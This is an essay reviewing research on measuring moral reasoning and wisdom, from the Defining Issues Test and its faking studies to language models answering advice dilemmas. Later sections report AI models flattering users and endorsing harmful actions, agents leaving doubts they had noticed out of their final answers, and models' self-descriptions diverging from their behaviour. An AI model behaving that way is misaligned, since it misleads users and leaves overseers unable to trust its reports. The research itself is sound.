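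Kohlberg interviewed people and scored their explanations. James Rest, who developed the Defining Issues Test in the 1970s, instead gave people a list of considerations to choose from. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* defends this choice by arguing that people have a very limited ability to explain their own thinking and are unaware of much of what drives their decisions. Someone may recognize an important consideration without being able to put it into words.

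The best-known dilemma on the test is about Heinz, whose wife is dying. A druggist has a medicine that might save her but charges far more than Heinz can pay, and Heinz wonders whether to steal it. Respondents read 12 considerations, rate how important each one is, and rank the top four. Here are six of the 12, mostly in paraphrase:

| Consideration | How the test classifies it |
|---|---|
| Whether a loving husband would naturally care enough to steal | Stage 3 |
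| Whether people will uphold the community's laws | Stage 4 |
| Whether stealing would do more total good for society | Principled |
| Whether the law is blocking the most basic claim of any member of society | Principled |
| Whether the druggist can hide behind a worthless law that protects the rich | Anti-establishment |
| Whether "the essence of living is more encompassing than the termination of dying" | Meaningless |

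The top-ranked consideration earns 4 points, the next 3, then 2 and 1. Suppose someone ranks total good first, the basic claim second, the community's laws third and the loving husband fourth. The first two, which are principled, earn 7 of the 10 points. The main result, the P score, is the percentage of points that go to principled considerations across all the dilemmas. On the short version with three dilemmas, it can't exceed 90 because there aren't enough principled considerations to fill all four ranks in every dilemma. Whether the respondent thinks Heinz should steal the drug doesn't affect the score.

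*Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* reports that education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variance in P scores. This would be expected if the test measured growing moral understanding, but years of education also teach people to favor abstract statements.

### Statements that sound lofty and mean nothing

Rest had good reason to worry about abstract statements. Kunka reports that in a 1973 study, Rest asked people to rate and rank arguments from different stages and tested which ones they understood. People tended to prefer arguments from the highest stages, often without showing any sign of understanding them. Rest considered whether people dimly sensed that the higher arguments were better or just liked the complicated wording.

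The meaningless items are meant to catch people who choose statements for their wording. The statement about the essence of living sounds solemn and principled, but it doesn't help Heinz decide what to do. Someone who ranks it highly probably isn't choosing by meaning. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, which used a revised version of the test with five dilemmas, explains that the items are there to detect people who might, for instance, be trying to fake a good score. A score above 8 on these items can be grounds for excluding someone.

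A study can lose a lot of its data by excluding people this way. Bean, Bernardi and Massey (2001), in *DIT scores and political ideology*, dropped 28 of their 126 accounting students for failing either this check or a consistency check. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *DIT2*, changed how the test detects unreliable answers so that it would exclude fewer people.

This check is a good idea, and Grossmann's interviews have nothing like it, but it catches only crude imitation. Someone who has learned that appeals to the good of society are well received, and that vague talk about essences is not, will pass the check and still score highly. That person may understand Heinz's problem no better than the people the researchers excluded.

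### Trying to score above one's level

Kohlberg's theory predicts that people who try to fake their scores can lower them but not raise them, because they understand the stages they have passed through but not the stages above them.

In *Susceptibility to Faking of the Defining Issues Test of Moral Development*, McGeorge (1975) tested whether people could fake their scores. According to Bean and colleagues, three randomly assigned groups took the test twice. One group received the ordinary instructions both times. The other two received them once, and the other time one group tried to "fake good" and the other tried to "fake bad." Some people faked the first time and others the second. Those faking bad lowered their scores, but those faking good did not significantly raise theirs.

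Rest took this as support for the test, and it does match the prediction, but there is a less interesting explanation. People taking a test of moral judgment under ordinary instructions presumably already pick the considerations they think are best. Asking them to give the best answers they can ("fake good") therefore changes the task very little, while asking them to "fake bad" gives them a new one.

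People may also disagree about what a good answer is. Kunka describes an experiment by Meehan, Woll and Abbott (1979) that used a different questionnaire, the Survey of Ethical Attitudes. High and low scores on it correspond to two opposing moral outlooks. When the researchers told participants only to present themselves favorably, 12 raised their scores, eight lowered them and five kept the same score. If McGeorge's participants also disagreed about which answers looked good, their attempts could have canceled out.

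In *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, Hau asked Chinese junior high school students to answer as someone with high, or low, principles of justice would, and found that they could not fake high principles. This is better evidence for a ceiling than McGeorge's result, because the students had a more definite person to imitate. But they were young, and may not have known what someone with high principles would say.

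Adults do seem to know. In *Moral Reasoning from the Perspective of Others* (1976), Yussen asked people to answer as an "average philosopher" would, and their scores went up. Rest replied that they had merely associated abstract wording with philosophers. That may well be true, but it would mean that people can score above their own level by going by the wording, at least if they know whose wording to follow.

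### Answering as a radical

Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) made a more serious challenge in *The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning and Political Orientation*. They suspected that whether people give conventional or principled answers mostly reflects whether they are conservative or liberal. As Kunka describes the experiment, right-wing, moderate and left-wing participants took the Defining Issues Test once as themselves and once as either an extreme conservative or a far-left radical.

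When participants answered as themselves, the left-wing group scored higher for principled reasoning than the other two groups, and the right-wing group scored higher for stage 4. When they answered as a radical, all three groups' principled scores rose to the same level. When they answered as an extreme conservative, all three groups' principled scores fell to the same level. Right-wing participants could therefore produce highly principled answers when asked to, but didn't choose them when answering as themselves.

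This also offers a new explanation for McGeorge's result. A conservative who tries to fake good will pick the answers that are best by conservative standards, and may see nothing especially good about statements that question the law. They would then fail to raise their score because they disagree with the scoring, even if they understand it well.

The test's defenders answered that people can pick the right statements without understanding them. Kunka reports that Thornton and Thornton (1983) thought right-wing participants might have relied on superficial cues, such as fancy wording or a hint of rebellion against the social order. Barnett, Evans and Rest (1995) argued similarly in *Faking Moral Judgment on the Defining Issues Test* that people playing a radical look for anti-establishment statements, which can incidentally raise their principled score. The consideration about the law blocking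 a basic claim sounds rather rebellious. Someone choosing statements for that reason should also be drawn to the one about a worthless law that protects the rich, which earns no principled points.

This account of what the fakers were doing is plausible, but it creates a problem for the test. Kunka calls the argument a "two-edged sword" because if a person asked to play a radical can choose principled statements without understanding them, an actual radical answering sincerely can too, and the test can't distinguish the two. Barnett, Evans and Rest can keep Kohlberg's claim that people can't reason above their level only by accepting that people can score above it.

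Another possible defense of the test is that real understanding includes seeing that principled reasoning is superior. Kunka points out that anyone who rejects Kohlberg's ranking, including his critics, would then count as failing to understand it, and that no evidence could ever count against the theory.

### What people do when they know what the test rewards

Fisher and Sweeney studied the same problem in two experiments with accounting students, which Bean and colleagues summarize. In the first experiment, published in 1998, the 112 students took the short version of the test as themselves and then, two weeks later, as either an "extremely liberal" or an "extremely conservative" person. Scores rose in the liberal role and fell in the conservative one, much as Emler, Renwick and Malone had found.

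The second experiment, from 2001, dropped the role-playing. Fisher and Sweeney randomly assigned 221 students to take the test either with the ordinary instructions or with a note that it measured moral judgment. They asked the students who got the note to identify the statements *designed* to represent the highest level. This differs from asking people to fake good because students had to judge what the test's designers had in mind, which they could do without agreeing with them.

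Liberals scored higher than moderates and conservatives with the ordinary instructions, but the three groups scored about the same with the note (p = 0.92). Conservatives who saw the note scored higher than those who didn't, and moderates showed no significant difference. Liberals who saw the note scored lower, though this result was weak (p < 0.10). Conservatives apparently recognized more of the principled statements than they endorsed. If the drop among liberals is real, some of their ordinary score came from agreeing with statements they didn't recognize as the most advanced.

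Bean and colleagues were not convinced, and ran their own version of the role-playing experiment with the 98 students who passed their checks. Liberals did not score higher than the other students to begin with. Students who weren't conservative did not lower their scores when answering as a conservative, and students who weren't liberal raised theirs slightly but not significantly when answering as a liberal. The researchers also found that Stage 6 considerations made up 46% of the average principled score in the 1998 data, compared with 19% in a sample of college graduates that Rest had used as a standard, and they couldn't explain the difference.

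That is a reason to be careful with the 1998 result, but the failure to repeat it is also fairly weak evidence. Bean and colleagues divided 98 students by three political orientations and three roles, an average of about 11 per combination, and an experiment that small can easily miss a real change. They also objected that Fisher and Sweeney's seven-point political scale left only one point for moderates, and *The Influence of Political Ideology on DIT Scores* likewise suggests that the measurement of political orientation may be to blame. A measurement problem could affect comparisons between liberals and conservatives, but it doesn't explain as easily why students' scores went up in one randomly assigned role and down in the other.

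Rest's collaborators accept that politics and moral judgment overlap, but they reject the claim that political identity can explain the scores and the findings based on them (Thoma et al., 1999, *What does the DIT measure?*). The faking experiments can't settle this disagreement because they record only which statements people pick. Settling it requires a separate measure of understanding.

Marx (2005), in *Understanding The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning And Liberalism-Conservatism*, developed a separate test of how well people comprehend moral arguments. Comprehension and liberalism were only weakly correlated, and each independently predicted moral reasoning scores. Marx concluded that the Defining Issues Test partly reflects moral development but overstates it for liberals, who start to prefer principled statements earlier in their development than conservatives do. If that is right,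 when a liberal and a conservative get the same score, the conservative probably understands the arguments somewhat better.

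## Language models answering advice-column dilemmas

A language model can write a whole answer in the style of a thoughtful adviser, whereas someone who plays a radical on the Defining Issues Test only has to pick statements from a list. In 2024, for a BBC article by the science journalist David Robson, two of the leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus, answered letters to "Dear Abby". Assistants in Igor Grossmann's group scored the answers on the dimensions that Grossmann uses for people.

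### The 2024 test

Robson judged the models roughly on a par with people, but the marks for the letter about the husband who sets the couple's bedtime were very uneven. The answer got two points out of three for change, for compromise and for resolution, and zero for humility and for perspectives. (The scale in Grossmann's manual starts at 1, so the assistants must have used a different one, and their marks don't line up exactly with the human averages.)

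A single hopeful prediction would score about the same. Suppose a model wrote only, "They will talk it over and settle on a bedtime that suits them both." Under the manual's rules, that sentence counts as mentioning a compromise, a change and an end to the conflict, but not anything the letter leaves out or how the husband sees the matter. The bedtime letter was also the one for which wisdom researchers showed no preference for the high-scoring human answers, so it isn't clear that a higher-scoring reply would have been better advice.

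The zeros are also hard to interpret. A model may leave out a hedge because it can't detect the limits of its knowledge, or because its default style is to give advice directly. Johnson and colleagues mention research in which asking a model "could you be wrong?" led it to consider possible errors and biases. If one short question can bring out the missing marker, its absence is little evidence of what the model can or can't do. But a marker that is so easy to elicit isn't much evidence of good judgment either.

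Grossmann called the analysis "quick and dirty" and distinguished between resembling wise reasoning and using it. The facsimile problem applies here too, because the scores are evidence only of resemblance.

The latest published scoring of language models on Grossmann's dimensions seems to be an informal test of two models that their makers have long since replaced. The closest newer study is *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), which reports how nine families of models did on a questionnaire about five virtues. Over 44 complete runs, practical wisdom had the highest average, at 90.4 out of 100, and temperance the lowest, at 76.9. GPT scored 92.3 for practical wisdom, Gemini 90.6 and Claude 89.3. Scores this high and this close together could mean that all the models are wise, or that they can all recognize which answers score well on a questionnaire about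 virtue, which is an old problem with the Defining Issues Test.

*CLASH* (2025) describes a test that is less like Grossmann's but more informative about the markers. Models had to judge high-stakes dilemmas from the perspectives of different people, some of whom would be torn between two values. Humans got 92.8% right overall, and the models struggled with ambivalence. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-3.1 often hedged in their written reasoning, with phrases such as "might be acceptable", but then gave a definite answer. A rater looking for recognition of uncertainty would have found it in that reasoning, even though it didn't affect the verdict.

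### A benchmark built from the human tests

Johnson, Grossmann and colleagues propose a more careful way to test models. They would write new, detailed variants of the dilemmas that researchers already use to measure wise reasoning in people. Human raters, such as experts, would score the models' answers much as they score people's, or other models could do the scoring if their scores converge. The benchmark would also include problems that AI agents may face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

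Johnson and colleagues prefer advice-column dilemmas to two easier options. One is to test calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, as most work on metacognition in models does. The methods are good enough to use on animals, but the tasks are narrow and well defined, unlike a family quarrel. The other is to borrow tasks from psychology experiments, but those usually give little context and record only the outcome. They think a test of wisdom needs a lot of context, because what is wise depends on the situation, and must assess the reasoning as well as the answer.

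New scenarios would stop a model from repeating training text about the headstone letter, but it could still use a manner that suits any quarrel between siblings. To detect that, the variants would have to include cases like Willa's exploited child, and the raters would have to deduct marks for recommending a compromise.

Judging the reasoning is even harder, because the raters would see only what the model writes about its reasoning. Johnson and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that models make up their explanations, even when researchers prompt them to reason step by step.

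People's explanations may not reveal their reasoning either. Johnson and colleagues discuss the view that people have no hidden reasoning to report, and that they explain a decision by working backward from what they did to a plausible story. If that is right, Grossmann's interviews gave no direct evidence of how people reasoned. But higher scores in people did predict less brooding and better relationships. No comparable finding exists for language models, and it is hard to say what outcome could be measured in place of brooding. Until somebody finds an outcome that a model's wisdom score predicts, a high score on the new benchmark would mean less than the same score from a person.

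This is probably the best argument for Johnson and colleagues' further requirement, contact with real situations. They call benchmarks a crucial start but say that "there is no substitute for interacting with the real world". This follows from their view that people need wisdom when nobody can list the possible outcomes, when the process behind events keeps changing, or when a situation is far outside anyone's experience. A benchmark can't include a situation that nobody has thought of. They conclude that there is a built-in limit on how well anyone can evaluate wisdom in advance, and that society should therefore introduce these systems slowly.

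They also expect human users and other stakeholders to be the final judges of whether autonomous AI is wise. That would be reassuring if people were good at recognizing wise advice.

### Readers who preferred the model's advice

People like the advice that language models write. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions at random from ten well-known columns, including "Dear Abby". On a single day in June 2023, they gave each question to ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and kept its first reply. They did not instruct it to be empathetic. They removed anything that would identify the author of an answer. Each of 404 people recruited online read one question with the columnist's answer and ChatGPT's, and said which was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was better.

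ChatGPT won on all five measures. Its answers averaged 281 words to the columnists' 142, so the researchers ran a second survey with 401 new people in which ChatGPT had to keep to the columnist's length. It won on all five again. The published test statistics for the second survey imply that about 77% of participants found ChatGPT's answer more complete, 75% more balanced, 74% more helpful, 73% better and 69% more empathetic.

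Participants couldn't tell which answer came from the computer (54% guessed correctly in the first survey and 49% in the second). Most still said they would want a human to answer their own questions (77% in the first survey and 85% in the second).

The comparison with professionals is out of date because GPT-4 is several generations old, but the findings about readers may still hold. ChatGPT's lead was widest on completeness and balance, which readers can check from the form of an answer. To judge whether the advice is helpful, they would have to know more about the couple.

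University of Melbourne's *Move over, agony aunt* quotes from ChatGPT's and a columnist's answers to the same dilemma. A woman and her boyfriend are in love, but their careers are pulling them toward different places, and she doesn't like the idea of a long-distance relationship. ChatGPT suggests that they talk about a future in which they could meet halfway, perhaps in a coastal town near mountains. If that fails, they might have to put their careers first, and whatever they choose should feel right for both of them. The columnist begins, "What the hell are you talking about?" and points out that the woman, who had already surprised herself by falling in love when she didn't think she was capable of it, now won't even *try* six months apart.

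ChatGPT's answer offers a compromise, considers more than one outcome and shows some concern for both people. Apart from details of the setting, most of it would fit any couple with jobs in different places. The columnist's answer is rude and considers only one course of action, but it uses two details from the letter that bear on what the woman should do: the separation would last six months, and she has been wrong about herself before. The columnist may still be wrong about her. A reader who had to say which answer was more balanced would understandably choose ChatGPT's, but that choice wouldn't settle which advice she should take.

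Knowledge at Wharton describes a 2023 blind test in which the business professor Christian Terwiesch and two colleagues compared ChatGPT's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes "The Ethicist" for *The New York Times*. Randomly chosen participants preferred the AI's advice 59.6% of the time. Experienced professionals, including ethics professors and clergy, seem to have been less impressed, as they couldn't tell whether it was more or less useful than Appiah's. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that the moral reasoning of language models is "way better" than the average human's. Reader ratings can't support so strong a claim, because they only record the impressions of people who never had to follow the advice.

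### Credit for thinking hard

One reason to distrust readers' approval is that people give credit for careful thinking on top of the credit they give for being right. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports 11 studies with about 3,000 people in all, plus two with language models. Participants read short descriptions of people solving complex reasoning problems, who either followed their intuition with little time or effort or reflected deeply with a lot of both. The descriptions gave the person's accuracy as very high or very low, or left it out. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, the person's reasoning ability and intelligence, and how far they would follow the person's advice.

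Participants rated the deliberate thinkers higher at every level of accuracy. In the first study, the gap was largest (up to 1.58 standard deviations) when the description left out accuracy, but it persisted when both people were very accurate and when both were very inaccurate. Because "very high" is a bit vague, participants might have assumed that the careful person was slightly more accurate. So in another study the researchers gave exact test scores, such as 95% for both, and the preference remained. French and Indian participants showed it too, as did people who had about six seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of crosses.

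In one study, participants could bet on which person would solve a new problem, with a £1 bonus for a correct choice. About 77% bet on the accurate deliberator and 22% on the accurate intuitive thinker. This suggests that they meant what they said in their ratings. (That study used the vague description of accuracy, however, so some of them may have been betting on a difference they had inferred.)

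The preference for advisers who visibly deliberate may be reasonable. Someone who thinks carefully may handle an unfamiliar problem better than someone with the same record who goes by instinct, and can perhaps explain the answer. But if two advisers are equally likely to be right, the one who visibly deliberates gets more trust than the advice warrants. De Neys and Raoelison warn that both human and AI advisers could exploit this by presenting recommendations of any quality as the product of deliberation.

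This preference for deep reflection may not carry over to advice columns, for two reasons. The participants read that someone had reflected deeply, and didn't have to infer it from hedges and lists of viewpoints. De Neys and Raoelison also doubt that the preference extends to very subjective matters such as romantic choices, where people may prefer a quick and heartfelt answer. A quarrel about who pays for a headstone is somewhere between a very subjective matter and an objective one.

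In the two studies with language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same descriptions and also preferred the deliberate thinkers. Their average ratings differed from people's by only 0.62 and 0.44 points, respectively. Johnson and colleagues would let models score the proposed benchmark if their scores converge with people's. The scores did converge here, but the models and people shared a preference for deliberation that didn't depend on accuracy. Agreement between human and model raters could therefore mean that both respond to the same surface markers.

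### Advice about one's own conflicts

Unlike the readers in Howe and colleagues' surveys, people who ask a chatbot for advice usually have a stake in the dilemma, and they like rather different answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. According to Stanford University (2026), when users described harmful actions, including deceitful and illegal ones, the models endorsed the behavior 47% of the time.

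Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The Decoder gives the example of someone who hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The most popular human reply explained that the lack of cans is deliberate, because visitors are supposed to take their trash home. In GPT-4o's reply, the person's intention to clean up was "commendable" and the lack of cans was unfortunate. This reply is considerate and attentive to the person's circumstances, but it misses the reason the park has no cans, which decides the question.

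The *Science* paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people. A preprint with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two experiments in detail. In the first, 804 people read a dilemma in which the Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either took the writer's side or agreed with the community, and answered questions as if they were the writer. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had modified to be sycophantic or not. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

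| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's response | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects barely changed when the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. The lower willingness to apologize isn't proof of harm in every case, since some participants in the second experiment may have had nothing to apologize for.

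In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic responses were significantly less likely than the non-sycophantic ones to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Participants therefore gave higher ratings to the advice with less perspective-taking, whereas readers of other people's letters in Howe and colleagues' surveys favored the more balanced answer. The two results are compatible if people value balance in advice to strangers but agreement in advice to themselves, much as they reason more wisely about other people's conflicts than about their own. The comparison is loose because Howe's readers chose between two answers, while Cheng's participants saw only one. Cheng's participants may also simply have disliked being contradicted.

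Approval is therefore an unreliable check on the markers. Depending on who is asking, people can approve of a balanced manner or a one-sided one, in either case without knowing whether the advice is good. In the second experiment, the researchers had set the sycophantic chatbot to take the participant's side before it received any details of the conflict. Its agreement was no evidence of who was right, but participants still trusted it more.

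## Professed humility and decisions about disability support

Besides measuring readers' approval, researchers can check advisers by comparing how humble they say they are with the decisions they make. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) did this with seven language models and 35 Polish physicians and psychologists in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders Assessment*. The models professed far more humility than the experts. The researchers concluded that humility was unrelated to consistent decisions in either group, but their data can't really support that conclusion.

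### The cases and the questionnaire

In Poland, local boards of physicians, psychologists and other specialists assess disability. Among other things, they decide whether a person needs constant or long-term care because of a substantially limited capacity to live independently. Under the regulations, this means an impairment that prevents someone from meeting their "basic life needs" without help. If the board finds that a person needs such care, the family can receive significant resources, which matters a great deal if a parent has to give up paid work to provide it.

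The 18 physicians and 17 psychologists each read ten invented descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD or dyslexia. After each one, they rated the person's functioning from 1 (significantly impaired) to 5 (very good) and said whether the person needed long-term care. The models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged 20 cases three times each. The researchers also varied the order of the information and the facial expression in an attached photograph. Neither change significantly affected the judgments of people or models, though both changes may have been too subtle.

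Everyone also completed the Specific Intellectual Humility Scale, which *Holding specific views with humility* (Hoyle, Davisson and colleagues, 2016) introduced to measure humility about a particular topic. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 to 5, so totals run from 9 to 45. The models averaged 41.43 (SD 1.99) and the experts averaged 29.03 (SD 8.05). The published test statistic implies that the model scored higher in about 241 of the 245 possible pairings of a model with an expert.

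### What counted as consistent

Wodziński and colleagues expected raters who thought people functioned worse to grant support more often. They compared raters' assessments of functioning with the number of people those raters judged eligible, and found no significant relation among either the experts or the models. They call this a lack of consistency.

However, a comparison between raters can miss consistency within each rater. For example, one psychologist might give five people a 2 and five people a 4, and grant support to those with a 2. A more optimistic colleague might give the same people a 3 and a 5, and grant support to those with a 3. Both follow their own ratings perfectly and grant support to five people, but their average ratings differ by a point. A better test would check, for each rater, whether support went to the people that rater considered worst off.

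The humility result has a similar problem. The researchers report that raters' humility scores were unrelated to how many people they found eligible and to how well they thought those people functioned. Neither outcome measures how consistent a rater is, and there is no obvious reason to expect humble psychologists to grant support to more or fewer people.

The two questions are also about different things. In one case, a ten-year-old boy has severe difficulty learning to read, but his social development is normal and he is persistent enough to work calmly for two hours. A rater could reasonably call his functioning impaired and still say he doesn't need constant care.

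In interviews, most psychologists included emotional, social and communication needs among "basic life needs", while most physicians meant activities such as getting out of bed, eating and dressing. The two professions rated functioning similarly, but psychologists granted support in an average of 5.35 of their ten cases and physicians in 3.67. The models averaged 3.57, and most of them used a definition of basic needs close to the physicians'. Pooling raters who apply different definitions may make their ratings and decisions look unrelated, even when each rater applies one definition consistently.

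Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows a clearer mismatch between words and decisions. It counted communication as a basic need, including the ability to understand others and express one's own needs, but this didn't lead it to grant support more often. A rater looking for surface markers would probably have given it credit for the broader definition. But this is only one model, and it wrote the definition in a separate query from its decisions.

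### Too little variation to show a relation

A better measure of consistency would not have helped much, because the models' humility scores were too similar. Suppose humility and consistency correlated at 0.5 among raters whose humility varied as much as the experts' did. If their humility varied only as much as the models' did, the correlation would be about 0.14, by the usual formula for restricted range. With seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant.

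The experts' scores varied enough, but there were few experts. *Intellectual humility and misinformation receptivity* (Bowes and Fazio, 2024) combined 27 papers covering 33,814 people. Self-reported humility correlated at −0.15 with believing misinformation and at 0.30 with behavior that goes against misinformation, such as taking precautions against COVID-19. If humility and consistent decisions correlated at 0.30, a study of 35 people would have roughly a 42% chance of detecting the correlation. At 0.15, the chance would be about 14%.

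So the study is weak evidence that humility and consistency are unrelated. It also gives no reason to think a gap between professed humility and judgment is unique to machines, because the researchers found the same gap in the experts. Its firmest result is the difference in average humility, which leaves open what the models' high scores mean.

### What a humility questionnaire measures

Wodziński and colleagues suspect that such questionnaires reflect sycophancy and safety training that teaches models to appear modest. Other research gives some support to the idea that models' self-descriptions have little to do with their behavior.

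Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how they would behave in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. With only a description of the situation, the models' predictions were almost unrelated to their behavior (a correlation of 0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behavior just as well (0.28). The models seem to have been describing AI assistants in general rather than themselves, which might explain why seven models from five companies got nearly the same humility score.

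Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' self-descriptions with human ratings of their answers. The correlation for caution was −0.14, even though the human ratings were most reliable for that trait. Self-reports may also differ from behavior for other virtues. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models rated their own altruism at 77.5% on average but behaved altruistically 65.6% of the time.

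Questionnaires are only somewhat more informative about people. In *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*, Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall three recent disagreements and report what they did in each, such as whether they listened carefully. Among 357 Americans, these reports correlated at only 0.28 with the General Intellectual Humility Scale, a widely used questionnaire. As with wise reasoning, most of the variation in humility (74% to 81% across the study's samples) was within individuals, from one disagreement to another.

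None of these questionnaires shows how humbly someone reasoned about the boy who couldn't read. To find out, researchers would have to look at the reasoning itself and check, for instance, whether a rater noticed what the description left out.

### Agents that notice a conflict and don't mention it

In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) looked for humility in the work of AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search over many steps. They found that some agents recognized problems along the way but left them out of their final answers, which is nearly the reverse of what the Polish questionnaires suggest.

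The researchers gave agents questions likely to produce a conflict. Some came with two passages that contradicted each other. Others were hard research questions on which the underlying model, without tools, had confidently given a wrong answer, so that searching might turn up evidence against its belief. A second language model then scored each agent's work in three ways:

| Score | What it measures |
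|---|---|
| Identify | How accurately the agent's intermediate steps separate conflict questions from comparison questions without a planned conflict |
| Solve | How often an agent that has noticed a problem makes a new tool call, repeats none, and finishes |
| Escalate | How often a wrong final answer tells the user about a specific uncertainty |

A generic hedge such as "please verify" doesn't count, but a specific one such as "one source reports 87 while another reports 95" does. The marker is therefore harder to produce without having noticed something, which is an advantage over most of the scoring described so far.

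Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the seven models in the Polish study. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require difficult web searches, it scored 90 out of 100 for identifying conflicts. It got 55.2% of the 116 conflict questions right, but didn't tell the user about a specific uncertainty in any of its about 52 wrong answers. OpenHands, an agent running on GPT-5, mentioned one in only 3.3% of its wrong answers to questions that came with contradictory passages.

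Across agents and sets of questions, the fitted rate of such warnings fell from about 38% where accuracy was low to under 10% where it was high. Sun and colleagues suggest that benchmarks and training may discourage agents from admitting doubt by giving credit for correct guesses but none for "I don't know". But the agents and questions differed in many other ways, so the trend doesn't show that becoming more accurate makes an agent less humble.

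The Escalate score also treats every wrong answer as one with uncertainty left to report. But an agent might notice a conflict, search further and wrongly decide that it has settled the matter. It would then be making an honest mistake by reporting no doubt, yet it would get the same zero as an agent that left out a doubt it still had.

The researchers then added a short instruction telling agents to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion and to state any remaining uncertainty. The table shows the results, in percentages, on conflict questions from MoNaCo, a question set that requires combining information from many documents.

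| Agent | Warnings before | Warnings after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 1.6 | 60.7 | 30.1 | 23.2 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 13.9 | 60.8 | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen-Agent (Qwen3.5-9B) | 16.7 | 44.9 | 26.9 | 25.9 |
| Nemotron-ToolOrchestra | 38.8 | 38.8 | 30.2 | 11.1 |

Three of the four agents could evidently report specific doubts much more often than they did by default, so their earlier silence was partly a matter of performance and not competence. (The researchers didn't test whether the drops in accuracy were statistically significant.)

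It is less clear whether the new warnings would help anyone. The researchers counted warnings only in wrong answers, so an agent that reported a specific doubt every time would score 100%. Users would also need to know how often warnings accompany right answers to judge how much a warning should lower their trust. Without that rate, the result does not show whether the agents' expressions of doubt are calibrated. A study that counts markers only among wise answers has the same gap.

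### A dialogue that raises humility scores

An instruction made agents sound humbler, and a conversation can do something similar for people. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) describes an experiment in which 400 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 for about 12 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to discuss intellectual humility. These participants explained it in their own words, applied it to scenarios, and came up with situations where it would help. The others talked about health care, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

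Participants rated six statements about their own humility from 1 to 7 before and after the conversation. Average scores rose by 0.26 points in the humility group and 0.07 in the other, a difference of 0.19 points, or 0.46 standard deviations. In the humility group, 14.5% of people improved by more than measurement error would readily explain, compared with 4.5% of the others. The difference between the groups was still 0.19 points two weeks later, when 346 people had complete data.

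The researchers measured humility only with this questionnaire, so the experiment can't show whether anything beyond participants' self-reports changed. The questionnaire's statements closely matched the lesson. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to teach awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, openness to opposing views and willingness to revise beliefs. Participants then rated statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." Someone who had just spent 12 minutes hearing why this is admirable might agree more strongly without becoming any readier to admit a mistake. The effect lasted two weeks, which suggests that it was more than a passing mood, but participants could still have remembered which answers the lesson favored.

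Mahjabin and Baten say they didn't test behavior because the same behavior can have different motives. Someone who stays polite in an argument may be humble or may just dislike conflict, and someone who looks for more information may be curious or anxious. They also point out that scores on humility questionnaires correlate with behavior such as seeking information. Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024), in *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, found that humbler people were better at telling true information from false. But those correlations come from people who hadn't just had a lesson on humility, and they may not hold for gains in scores that the lesson produced.

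The questionnaire has problems even without a lesson. In *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale*, Westbrook (2022) gave the same six statements to 481 people. Those with higher scores were little or no less likely to hold unwarranted beliefs, and they had a larger bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. Becoming humbler might even lower a person's score if they began to notice how often they dismiss other people's views.

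Since behavior in any one task is ambiguous, researchers could look at several tasks. They could also borrow the method of Rudnev and colleagues and ask participants, two weeks after the conversation, about disagreements they had had since. The answers would still be self-reports, but "Did you try to convince the other person?" is harder to answer by repeating a lesson on humility than "Are you open to changing your opinions?" Researchers could also ask the other person in the disagreement.

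## Words of uncertainty and actual confidence

Hedging is the easiest marker of wise reasoning to test against facts. Many factual questions have known answers, so when a person or a language model hedges on one, researchers can check whether the doubt was justified. It is hard to check whether someone was suitably humble about a family quarrel.

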